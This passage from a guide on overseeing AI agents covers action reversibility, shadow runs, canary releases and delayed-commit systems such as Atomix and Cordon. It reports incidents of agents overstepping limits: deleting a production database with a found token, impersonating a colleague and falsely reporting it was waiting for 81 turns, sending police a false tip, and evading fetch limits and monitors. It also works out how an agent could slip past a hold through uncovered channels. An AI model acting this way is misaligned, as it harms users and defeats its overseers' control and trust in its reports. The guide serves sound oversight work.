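A thank-you email to one customer is R4 but almost always harmless. If the agent orders 2,000 drills at €60 each and the supplier charges 10% for returns, the order is R2 and reversing it costs €12,000. Taking the shop's website down on its busiest day can do serious damage before anyone reverses it. Reading private records is R0 because it changes nothing, but it may break the law.

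An owner therefore also needs to judge how much harm an action could do. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades agents' actions by reversibility, scope (whether the effect reaches anyone besides the user) and privilege (whether the action gives someone new access). Cloud provider AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by both impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval.

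### How reversible actions add up

Suppose the shop has three copies of its customer list. If the agent deletes one or two, the shop can restore them from a remaining copy. Deleting the third is permanent, although the agent makes the same kind of call each time. A check of the current state before each call would catch the third deletion.

Other combinations are harder to catch because every step is acceptable by itself. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through, the total exceeds the budget, and the flight is non-refundable. Similarly, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol warn that a tool that searches email may be safe in one session but create a risk of data theft in another where the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages out.

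Actions that are easy to reverse individually can be hard to undo in large numbers. An employee can reverse one wrong product description in two minutes, but reversing 5,000 would take 167 hours, while other employees kept editing the same pages. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its least reversible step, which catches a single irreversible step among many harmless ones but gives 5,000 reversible edits the same score as one.

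Delegation makes the total even harder to predict. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts financial agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data at the bottom, through moving funds, to creating other agents at the top. It labels the top class "amplifying" because the new agent's actions may fall into any of the other classes.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, eleven days after the deletion described on Railway's forum, an AI agent sent the same API command and deleted a live database belonging to PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Jer Crane, the company's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when a credential failed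 to match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume.

The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it gave access to everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single delete command, and the live database was gone within nine seconds.

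When asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. But *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in the live system, so the mistake would have been easy to make.

PocketOS had assumed its backups would survive the loss of the volume, but Railway kept them in the volume itself. Railway's *Backups* documentation lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

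Crane's account ends with the data still missing, but Railway recovered it that Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out.

The agent's early steps, reading project files in staging, were R0. Opening the unrelated file and reading the token was also R0 because it changed nothing, but it made everything that followed possible. Sorting by reversibility does not flag a step like this. Reading the token would have been harmless if the token could manage only domains.

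The delete command was R4 because PocketOS had no recent enough tested copy elsewhere and Railway described API deletions as permanent. In hindsight R3 fits better, since another company's staff recovered the data, but PocketOS could not have counted on that beforehand. If the volume had really belonged to staging and PocketOS had kept a tested backup outside it, the deletion could have been R1.

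Railway announced on 1 May, in *Changelog #0288* (2026), that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours. Deleting an unused test volume is therefore now R1, provided someone notices within two days. Deleting a live database is still at least R3, because it makes a service unavailable to its users, and Waghmare and Sufi class loss of availability as R3.

### A procedure for classifying an agent's actions

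The owner should begin by listing everything the agent can do, which may go well beyond its official tools. PocketOS's agent could delete a database without a dedicated tool, because it could send web requests and read a file that contained a powerful token. The list should include the command line, every credential the agent can read, and any ability to start other agents.

Each tool then gets the class of the worst thing it can do. The owner lowers the class only for a narrowly defined form of the call. The definition must describe the safe form, since a rule that only checks for dangerous words such as "delete" will miss a harmful command that uses different ones. The tool shop's classes might look like this.

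| Tool | Worst class | Narrow form with a lower class | Test before lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | R4, as the address can carry data out | Fixed price-list addresses of known suppliers: R0 | Try other addresses and check that the tool refuses them |
| Edit the price list | R4, as customers may see and act on it | Unpublished draft with a saved copy: R1 | Restore the draft after a colleague has edited another line |
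| Order stock | R4, as some orders are final | Up to €200 from a supplier with a fixed cancellation fee: R2 | Cancel a real order and check the refund |
| Email customers | R4 | None | None |
| Run any command | R4 | None; offer narrower tools instead | None |

The tests matter because a documented undo command may not work in every situation. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, the usual way to undo a commit in Git, a version control system, worked for ordinary commits. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the same method restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. The owner should run the recovery with the permissions that will be available in an emergency, check that other people's later work survives, and measure how long it takes. The owner should also rely on a backup only if it would survive the action it is meant to reverse.

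Any call that is not on the list, or does not exactly match a narrow form, stays in R4. This will cause many unnecessary prompts at first, so the most frequent unknown calls are worth classifying early. The list also needs checking whenever a tool or service changes, because a provider can lengthen an undo window, as Railway did, or shorten one.

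## Trying actions out with shadow runs and small releases

An action's class depends on how hard a mistake would be to repair, not on how often the agent makes mistakes. An owner can estimate that frequency by first having the agent work on copies in a shadow run, then giving it a small share of the live work in a canary release. The agent doesn't wait for approval in either case, although a shadow run delays any benefit from its work.

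### Running the agent alongside the old system

The tool shop would start by having a separate program fetch each supplier's price file and give the agent a copy, while the employee who keeps the list works from the original. The agent should also get copies of everything else the employee uses, such as an email in which a supplier announced a discount, or the comparison will be unfair.

Next, the shop replaces each of the agent's write tools with a version that records the call and changes only a duplicate price list or a log of unsent emails. The agent's credentials for the real list should be read-only, so that if the shop forgets to replace a tool, any call to change that list fails.

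The shop then compares the two sets of results. The employee shouldn't see the agent's answer beforehand, since they might be tempted to copy it. When their prices differ, someone has to decide whether the agent was wrong, the employee was wrong, or both prices were acceptable.

The comparison should cover every effect the agent attempted as well as the finished work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who checked only the result would see an unfinished task, and would need a list of effects to discover the renamed account,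 which the agent never restored.

Finally, the shop needs a level of agreement at which the agent goes live, preferably chosen before anyone has seen the results. A single percentage won't do, because 99% agreement could mean that the other 1% were a few cents out or that they were €90 drills priced at €9. For ordinary disagreements, a sensible standard is how often two employees agree when they do the same work. Serious errors need their own limit. If the shop sees no serious error in n independent price changes, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

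3 / n

To rule out a rate above one in 500, the shop therefore needs 1,500 price changes without a serious error. If one serious error occurs, it needs about 2,400 price changes in total. If the shop edits the agent's instructions to fix that error, the count should start again, because the earlier results came from a different agent.

At 100 price changes a day, the trial lasts at least 15 working days, during which the shop pays for both the employee and the agent. Owners whose competitors have skipped the trial find this delay hardest to accept. The delay matters much less when the shop is replacing an existing agent with a newer version, since the old one can keep working while the new one runs in shadow.

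### Mirrored traffic, dry runs, branches and emulated tools

Mirrored traffic works well for agents that answer requests, such as customer questions. The system sends each request to both the old and the new version, but the customer receives only the old version's answer. The new version must not share any tool that can change data or issue refunds, or a customer who asks for one refund could get two.

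In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. This is easy if the tool has such a mode, but it only works well for single steps. If an agent creates a product page in a dry run and then tries to add a photo to it, the second step fails because the page doesn't exist.

A branch solves that problem by giving the agent a private version of the files or database, where later steps can build on earlier ones. Copying everything for each trial would be slow, so branching systems usually share the original and store only the differences. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces BranchFS, a Linux file system that works this way. When the agent reads a file it has not changed, BranchFS serves the original. The first time the agent changes a file, BranchFS copies the whole file into the branch and uses that copy from then on. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS hides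 the original by putting a marker in the branch. Committing the branch applies its deletions and changed files to the original, and aborting it discards them.

In a preliminary evaluation, BranchFS created a branch in under 350 microseconds, however large the original was, and committed small changes in under a millisecond. Both times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to choose its next step. BranchFS also captures changes that other tools miss. Wang and Zheng point out that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files don't capture changes made by shell commands, such as those that install a package.

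BranchFS was designed for agents that try several solutions at once and keep the first that passes its tests, so it is less suitable for human review. The original is read-only while any branch exists, which prevents conflicting edits. That is fine for a branch that lasts seconds, but if the shop left one open overnight for review in the morning, no employee could edit the price list in the meantime. *TClone* (2026), a system for agents that operate a desktop, is meant to let a person keep working and to merge the two versions afterwards.

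Branching the files alone can also be dangerous. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a running program with an open database connection. If the system branches the program but not the database, the program's "private" copy can still write to the shared database. Branching everything takes longer. The paper's prototype saved the file system alone in 66 milliseconds, but needed 1.46 seconds for 1 GB of files and memory. An existing tool took 8.84 seconds for the same job.

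The shop can't branch a supplier's ordering system or a customer's inbox, but it can use emulated tools, which accept the agent's calls and return invented but plausible replies. The replies can come from a simple script or from a language model told to play the supplier. Emulation lets the shop test irreversible actions and rare events, such as a supplier refusing a return, but the results become less reliable the more the emulated replies differ from real ones.

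### Cutting a trial off from the world

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an evaluation in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the web page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

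The police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This was luck, since the evaluation did not control what the police did with the tip. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) recounts. The police learned of it on 7 October and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The evidence was in Anthropic's logs all along, but logs can't help stop harm until someone searches them.

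Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with three other kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

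The link-shortening cases are especially relevant to shadow runs because they involved a technical limit as well as an instruction. A limit inside one tool leaves the agent free to look for another route. It is safer to block all outgoing connections at the network, outside the machine the agent controls, and to bring in copies of web pages and price files.

The owner must also check that the block works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth, from January 2026, only after coming across more transcripts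 in August.

A simple precaution is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before each run, and to cancel the run if the attempt succeeds. The trial also needs monitoring while it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company now has for this. When a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

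Some trials need a live connection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a security test to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real targets outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests until it tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. A trial like that is no longer a shadow run, so its owner should oversee it as live work.

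### What a shadow run cannot show

Nobody reacts to an action that only happens in a copy. A simulated trader can buy 10,000 shares at the displayed price, but a real order of that size might use up the cheapest offers and push the price up. The shop's shadow agent never gets an angry reply to its emails, and no competitor matches its price cuts.

On long tasks, the agent's copy also drifts away from the real state. Suppose the agent orders 40 drills in its copy on Monday while the employee really orders 20. On Tuesday a delivery note for 20 arrives, and the agent spends the morning chasing the other 20. Its behaviour that day doesn't show what it would do live. The shop can avoid this by resetting the copy to the real state every morning, but then it never finds out what the agent's order on Monday would have led to.

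Frequent resets can hide slow failures. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs back to their first uncorrected error. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, that error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible after another 67% of the run. In 72% of all the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, so a reviewer who reads a shadow run's intermediate steps may notice problems that a comparison of final results would miss. Nobody has yet measured how far people would agree with the model's tracing. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so they don't show how errors spread once other people respond to them.

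A model may also act differently when it suspects a test. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which models sometimes behaved differently when monitored.

### Starting with a small share of live work

Only live work can fill these gaps, and a canary release limits how much of that work is at risk. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, describes how it releases new software in its *Code Orange: Fail Small* posts. The software first handles traffic from the company's own employees, then from some free customers, then from a growing percentage of all customers. If the measurements become abnormal at any stage, the system returns to the old version without waiting for a person.

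An agent's owner can use the same routine for a new version of the agent and for the changes the agent makes. The first share should be work where mistakes do little harm, but similar enough to the rest to be informative. The shop might begin with 50 inexpensive products from several suppliers. If it chose only screws from its most reliable supplier, it would learn little about power tools.

Choosing what to measure is harder with an agent than with a web server. A broken server returns error codes, but an agent that mistakenly prices a drill at €9 causes a burst of orders, which looks like success if the shop only counts sales. Better measures would be profit per order, refunds, complaints and how often employees reverse the agent's changes. The shop should compare these with the same measures for products the agent doesn't yet handle, over the same days, because a holiday or a price rise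 would affect both groups.

Automatic reversal needs a threshold fixed in advance and an old version that still works. It can't undo sent emails, so a canary release helps there by sending only 20 and waiting for replies before sending more.

### Noticing a rise from 1% to 2%

Suppose an agent normally makes errors in 1% of requests, and a new version makes them in 2%. In 100 requests, the owner would expect two errors instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows how the increase becomes easier to detect with more requests, assuming that errors are independent and the owner checks once, at the end.

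| Requests watched | Reverse the release at | Chance of reversing a good release (1%) | Chance of catching the bad one (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 errors | 5% | 37% |
| 500 | 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 16 errors | 5% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 28 errors | 5% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 36 errors | under 0.1% | 76% |

About 1,000 requests are enough for most purposes if the owner knows the normal error rate well. If the owner must measure that rate at the same time in a comparison group, each group needs about 1,800 requests for a similar result. Checking after every request and stopping at the first bad-looking result causes more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs stricter thresholds.

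A 5% false-alarm rate may also be too high for a busy team. One of Cloudflare's systems started more than 50 releases in a week, so a 5% rate would mean two or three needless reversals. The settings in the last row of the table nearly eliminate these reversals but miss a quarter of the bad releases.

The size of the first share matters most when errors take time to appear. Let n be the number of requests needed, s the share of traffic in the canary, R the total requests per day, T the days before an error becomes visible, and d the increase in the error rate. Then

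extra errors before reversal = d × (n + s × R × T)

With 100,000 requests a day and errors that appear immediately, the bad version causes about 10 extra errors over 1,000 requests, whatever share of the traffic it handles. With a larger share, it reaches 1,000 requests sooner. But if errors take two days to appear, perhaps because customers have to receive their orders first, a 1% share leads to 30 extra errors and a 50% share to 1,010.

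The wait must therefore be long enough to cover both the requests and the delay. This is easy for Cloudflare but hard for a small business. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a tenth of them go through the canary, reaching 1,000 would take 50 days. The business's owner will learn more from a shadow run in which somebody checks every result. Canaries are also poor at finding rare disasters at any scale. An error that occurs once in 100,000 requests has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 1,000.

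### Two updates that went everywhere at once

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that it released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

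According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), Windows crashed because the update's rules for spotting attacks were written for 21 input values, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Tests had missed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never needed to read it. Several earlier updates also accepted anything there and worked. The July update was the first to require a particular value in that position, which made the software try to read past the end of its list. An automated validator had approved the update because it was also written to expect 21 values.

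A staged release would have limited the number of crashes, though it would not have fixed the mismatch. The fault appeared the next time Windows sent the software a certain kind of notification, so a first group would probably have started crashing within minutes. If that group had been 1% of the machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. Withdrawing the update quickly was not enough, because that didn't restart computers that had already crashed. The number of working installations didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July. CrowdStrike now sends each such update to a canary group and then to increasingly larger groups, waiting after each step, and lets customers choose when and where they receive it.

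Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 started with a change that the company was making gradually. According to its post-mortem (Cloudflare, 2025), engineers were updating permissions in a database, one part at a time. Every five minutes, a query on that database produced a file that helps Cloudflare's software recognize bots, and the system sent the file to every machine in the network. On the updated parts of the database, the query returned duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded the software's limit of 200 entries, which made the software fail.

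Since only part of the database had changed, some files were good and others bad. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time, which made an attack seem more likely. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first customer errors, but most traffic did not return to normal until 14:30, after engineers replaced the file with an older one.

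Changing the database gradually gave no protection because the file it produced went to every machine at once. If the file had also gone out in stages, only the machines that received it would have failed, and engineers could have compared them with the rest. Cloudflare estimates that the same fault would now affect at most a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible because the fault produced errors within minutes.

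In both cases the harmful change was data that software reads, not new software. Cloudflare already released its software in stages but sent configuration changes worldwide in seconds. An agent's owner could easily do the same by testing a new model carefully but letting a new instruction, a wider permission or a 5,000-line price list go live immediately.

Cloudflare sent the bot file quickly because attackers change their methods all the time and defences have to keep up. It has since kept much of that speed by updating its least critical systems faster and more often than its most critical ones. Releases also overlap, so engineers can start the next one while the last is still spreading.

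## Holding effects back until they are cleared

Even a good canary release lets a few mistakes reach customers. With a delayed commit, the agent does its whole job on live information, but its effects stay in storage until a person or program clears them. Programmers already work this way when they write code on a branch that reaches users only after a colleague approves it.

Some office services make it easy to hold an agent's actions back until they are cleared. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* suggests turning an agent's emails into drafts, its calendar events into tentative ones and its edits to shared documents into suggestions. If a service has no such feature, the owner needs software that sits between the agent and the service and holds each call until it is cleared. Somebody has to write that software separately for each service.

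### How Atomix decides when an effect is final

Most software that runs agents treats an effect as final once the tool returns an answer. This causes trouble when a later step fails or when two agents work on the same thing. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) groups related actions into a transaction and settles it as a whole in five steps.

1. Atomix opens the transaction and numbers its reads and effects by their place in the order of work.
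2. While the agent works, a small adapter for each tool records what the agent reads and what effects it wants.
3. Once no calls are outstanding, the program that coordinates the agents seals the transaction. Nothing can join it after that, and a late addition aborts it.
4. Atomix waits until no earlier work can still affect anything the transaction has read or wants to change.
5. The transaction either commits, which makes its effects final, or aborts, which discards them or offsets them where possible.

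Atomix handles each effect according to its type. If the effect is reversible, Atomix runs the call immediately and keeps instructions for compensating it later. If the effect only changes something local, such as a file, Atomix can buffer the call and run it at commit. If the effect is irreversible, Atomix holds the call at a gate until commit.

In the paper's example, an agent booking a holiday reserves a flight, a hotel and a car at once, and receives real confirmations from the providers. Atomix holds the customer's confirmation email at the gate. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email, so the customer never receives a false confirmation. However, the hotel has already seen the reservation and may charge a cancellation fee.

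Effects that happen immediately are visible before anyone has cleared them. If the tool shop wants an employee to see a new price before customers do, it must hold the price change until the employee clears it, even though the change is easy to reverse.

### The commit rule

A sealed transaction T may commit only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

R(T) is the set of resources, such as files, prices or bookings, that T has read or may change. e(T) is the highest number among T's recorded reads and effects. Each resource r has a counter, frontier(r), which reaches a number only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has committed or aborted. T waits for all earlier work on the resources it uses to finish, and for nothing else.

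Suppose one of the shop's agents is changing the price of a drill in transaction 4, while another reads that price and writes a customer email in transaction 7. Even if transaction 7 is ready first, its email has to wait for transaction 4. If transaction 4 aborts, the email can go out. If transaction 4 commits a new price, the email is out of date, so Atomix aborts transaction 7 and runs it again with the new price. A transaction that only concerns ladders doesn't delay either one.

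The rule checks order and completeness, but not the quality of the email's content. Atomix lets the owner add a test for that in a hook, which runs just before the commit. In 22 trials with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 when the hook had no test and none when it had one. The second result depends entirely on how good the test is.

The hook could call a human reviewer or an automated check, though the paper does not test human review. A slow reviewer would also hold up other work. If an employee takes two hours to clear a change to the drill's price, every later transaction that uses that price must wait too.

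### How well Atomix works

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery from faults on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks, using GPT-4.1. In the hardest version, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a lost reply after the tool had already acted. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without leaving duplicated or half-finished effects.

Atomix had 17 clean successes in 30 tasks (57%), while six alternatives scored between 0 and 7%. Checkpoint-replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs it again, succeeded in 16 tasks, a statistical tie with Atomix.

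Real tools rarely fail 30% of the time, and Atomix's lead was smaller in other tests. At a 10% fault rate on the same tasks, Atomix reached 73%, checkpoint-replay 63% and the others 23 to 40%. On web browser tasks with a 30% fault rate, Atomix reached 57% and a method that combines locks, a log and rollback reached 48%.

The test of irreversible effects, which is more relevant to oversight, used 500 emails that should not go out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had relied on outdated information. Atomix released none of them, and it released all 500 valid emails in a matching set. Checkpoint-replay let 200 invalid emails through because it repeated calls that had already gone out. A method using only compensation let 400 through.

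Two other methods also released none, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's hold adds under 8 microseconds of computing time to each step.

These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers labeled the email tool as the wrong type, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Atomix also cannot guarantee that several irreversible effects will either all happen or all fail. If a transaction contains two payments, the first can go through and the second can fail. Atomix can then only report what happened.

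### Cordon adds intent, authority and policy

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a delayed commit to guard against actions that are acceptable one by one but harmful together. In its example, an agent investigating a service outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to the team. Each step is normal, but the message may reveal the key.

Cordon keeps the agent's file changes in a shadow copy and its outgoing actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each step used, so it can trace the message back to the secret even if the agent has rephrased everything. A transaction T can commit at time t only if

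valid(T, Cₜ) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D), where Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

The external effects E must still be waiting in the outbox, and Cordon must still be able to undo the local writes W and deletions D. The transaction must also fit the user's current intent Iₜ, the agent's authority Aₜ and the system's policy Pₜ, which have a time subscript because they can change during a hold. If the user cancels the task or the owner withdraws a permission at noon, an effect prepared at eleven should no longer go out.

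The researchers built 45 risky workflows in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. Without protection, the agent committed a forbidden effect in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped the effect in 14 workflows, detected it only afterwards in five and missed it in 26, while Cordon stopped it in all 45. But the rules Cordon enforces also defined what counted as a violation, so this is better evidence that Cordon enforces its rules than that the rules cover the risks an owner will face.

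Cordon did not make the agent noticeably worse at harmless work. The agent completed 90% of a set of τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and it completed all of a set of command-line tasks either way. In the risky workflows, a policy of approving everything raised the average task time by 22.7%, from about 26 to 31 seconds. A real reviewer would usually take much longer than five seconds.

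Either system could still let the drill's €9 price through. Atomix would release the price once earlier work on it had finished. Cordon would release it if the shop had authorized the agent to set prices and had no rule against large cuts. The shop still needs such a rule, or an employee who checks the prices.

Both systems also control only the calls that pass through them. miclchen considers what this means for an agent deliberately trying to cause harm. If a monitor catches a share p of harmful actions and people can take back a share r, we might expect a share (1 − p)(1 − r) to succeed. With p at 89% and r at 95%, that is about one in 180. But this assumes that the monitor's misses are spread evenly and that the agent doesn't choose its actions with the hold in mind. If the agent always uses a channel the hold doesn't cover, 11% of its harmful actions succeed, and more if the monitor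 also catches a smaller share on that channel.

### What the agent does in the meantime

If an email is held for review but the agent thinks it was sent, the agent may send a follow-up to a customer who never received the first one. The owner can avoid this by telling the agent that the email is pending, or can let it work in a virtual version of the world and sort out the differences later. miclchen points out that the first option complicates the agent's task, while the second can spread errors if a reviewer rejects something.

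Combining two approaches works well for the price list. Cordon lets an agent read its own unreleased file changes, so later edits can build on earlier ones. Atomix reports to the agent that a gated email is queued. With both, the shop's agent could see the new price in its draft list and know that customers haven't heard about it yet.

The wording of such messages matters because an agent that receives a false refusal may abandon a good plan or look for a way around the refusal. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a case in which a user stopped an agent while an approval request was open, and the agent was told "denied, do not retry" even though nobody had refused anything. The paper suggests separate messages for a step that did not run, a step that did not finish, and a step that nobody refused.

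The agent can also do other work while it waits for approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a call that needs approval returns a reference number, and the system notifies the agent when the answer arrives. *AutoSwarm* (2026), which coordinates groups of agents, suspends only the work that needs the missing answer. Before suspending it, the system checks that whoever must answer isn't waiting for that same work, since both would then be stuck.

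Atomix's separate counters can save a lot of time when many agents share a system. In a test with 64 agents working on unrelated tasks, a single shared lock made each task wait 2.4 seconds on average, and the separate counters removed that wait.

Recording that an email uses a certain price is fairly easy, but knowing what else the price has influenced is harder, because anything the agent writes in that session after reading the price could reflect it. Treating all later work as dependent on the price is safe, but makes the hold almost as disruptive as stopping the agent. Starting a new session for each unrelated product would keep the number of possible dependencies small.

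### A refusal after two hours

Suppose the shop holds the agent's work until an employee clears it. One morning the agent has five jobs. At 11:00 the employee rejects the first one because the drill should cost €90.

| Time | The agent's work | Uses the drill's price? | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:10 | Prices the drill at €9 | – | Redo |
| 9:10–9:40 | Writes an email offering the drill | Yes | Redo |
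| 9:40–10:20 | Updates paint prices | No | Keep |
| 10:20–10:45 | Prices a bundle of the drill and a set of bits | Yes | Redo |
| 10:45–11:00 | Rewrites the descriptions of ladders | No | Keep |

The agent must redo 65 minutes of work and can keep 55. The system has to withdraw the bundle even if the wrong price, €9, doesn't appear in it, so searching for that price would not be enough. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to sets of linked documents. If the system blocks one item, it must also block everything derived from it, including summaries and saved copies, unless someone removes the dependency and checks the rest again.

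The wrong price should also be deleted from the agent's notes, or the agent may use it again. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data analysis agent that keeps failed attempts out of its memory and later steps.

The shop could instead have had the agent wait at 9:10, or do only the unrelated jobs until the employee answered. This table shows when the agent would finish all five jobs, assuming the employee clears the corrected price immediately.

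| Arrangement | Finish if the employee approves | Finish if the employee refuses | Work redone after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent waits | 12:50 | 13:00 | 10 minutes |
| The agent does only unrelated jobs | 11:55 | 12:05 | 10 minutes |
| The agent does everything | 11:00 | 12:05 | 65 minutes |

Working ahead on the email and the bundle never makes the agent finish later than doing only the unrelated jobs, but it wastes 55 minutes of the agent's work if the employee refuses the change. If the employee refuses 5% of changes, then on average working ahead saves 52 minutes and wastes less than three.

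Long chains of held changes are riskier. If a step builds on ten held changes, each with a 5% chance of refusal, the agent has a 40% chance of having to redo that step. At some depth, it makes sense for the agent to switch to other work until the employee has cleared part of the chain.

### When nobody answers

A held effect also needs a rule for when no reviewer responds. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of automated workflows on the n8n platform, recommends planning for timeouts and missing responses as well as for approval and rejection.

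If no decision arrives in time, the system can drop the held effect. In *Right to History* (2026), a timeout has the same result as a rejection, and Cordon also rolls back the agent's changes after a timeout. The system can instead release the effect. *Think Before You Act* (2026) does something similar with an automated check, which can send a proposed write back to the agent twice. The next version goes ahead unchecked, so that the check can't block the agent forever.

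The default when a reviewer doesn't respond determines whether the person is in the loop or on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. Nothing happens without a person if the default is to block, but if the default is to release, the person has only a veto, and not responding has the same result as approving. Owners under competitive pressure will prefer release because their output then doesn't depend on how quickly staff respond. But release also lets harmful actions through when reviewers are overloaded, for example by a sudden flood of harmless ones.

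AutoSwarm takes an approach between the two. When a reply doesn't arrive in time, it passes the question to the responsible agent's superior and never treats silence as acceptance.

The best default depends on the effect. At closing time, the shop could release price changes of less than 10%, hold larger ones until somebody answers, and drop offers that have expired. Dropping an effect can be riskier than releasing it. If the agent has prepared a warning that a drill can catch fire, failing to send it could be the worst outcome.

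Even an approval given quickly can be out of date by the time the system acts on it. If an employee approves a price at 11:00 and the supplier raises its own price at 14:00, the shop shouldn't publish the approved price at 17:00. *Right to History* repeats all its checks on an approved action, because permissions may have changed during the hold. *Faramesh* (2026) likewise treats a person's approval as new information for a fresh decision, not as a command to proceed.

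*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) ties each approval to the source of the request, the current state of the data and the version of the plan, and lets the system use it only once. An approval for one payment therefore can't cover a second. A stop should also cancel every open approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that clicking "Allow" on a request left on the screen after a stop can still run the step.

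### How long to hold

A hold gives people time to find mistakes, but delays good work as well. An extra hour is worthwhile as long as

p × L × s > k

As before, p is the fraction of actions that are harmful and L is the loss from each harmful one. Here s is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer finds during that extra hour, and k is the loss from delaying one effect by an hour.

In the earlier example of a day of approvals, the expected loss was $5 per action. If the reviewer finds 60% of the harmful actions in the first hour, 20% in the second and 5% in the third, holding effects for those hours prevents expected losses of $3, $1 and 25 cents per action. If each hour of delay costs 50 cents per action, the owner should hold effects for two hours, because the third hour would cost more than it saves.

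Holding back an agent's action helps only if someone reviews it during the hold. Gmail's 30-second window for taking back a sent email helps someone who notices a mistake at once, but not an employee who checks an agent's emails every hour. It is usually better to end the hold when the review ends than after a fixed time.

### Settlement in securities trading

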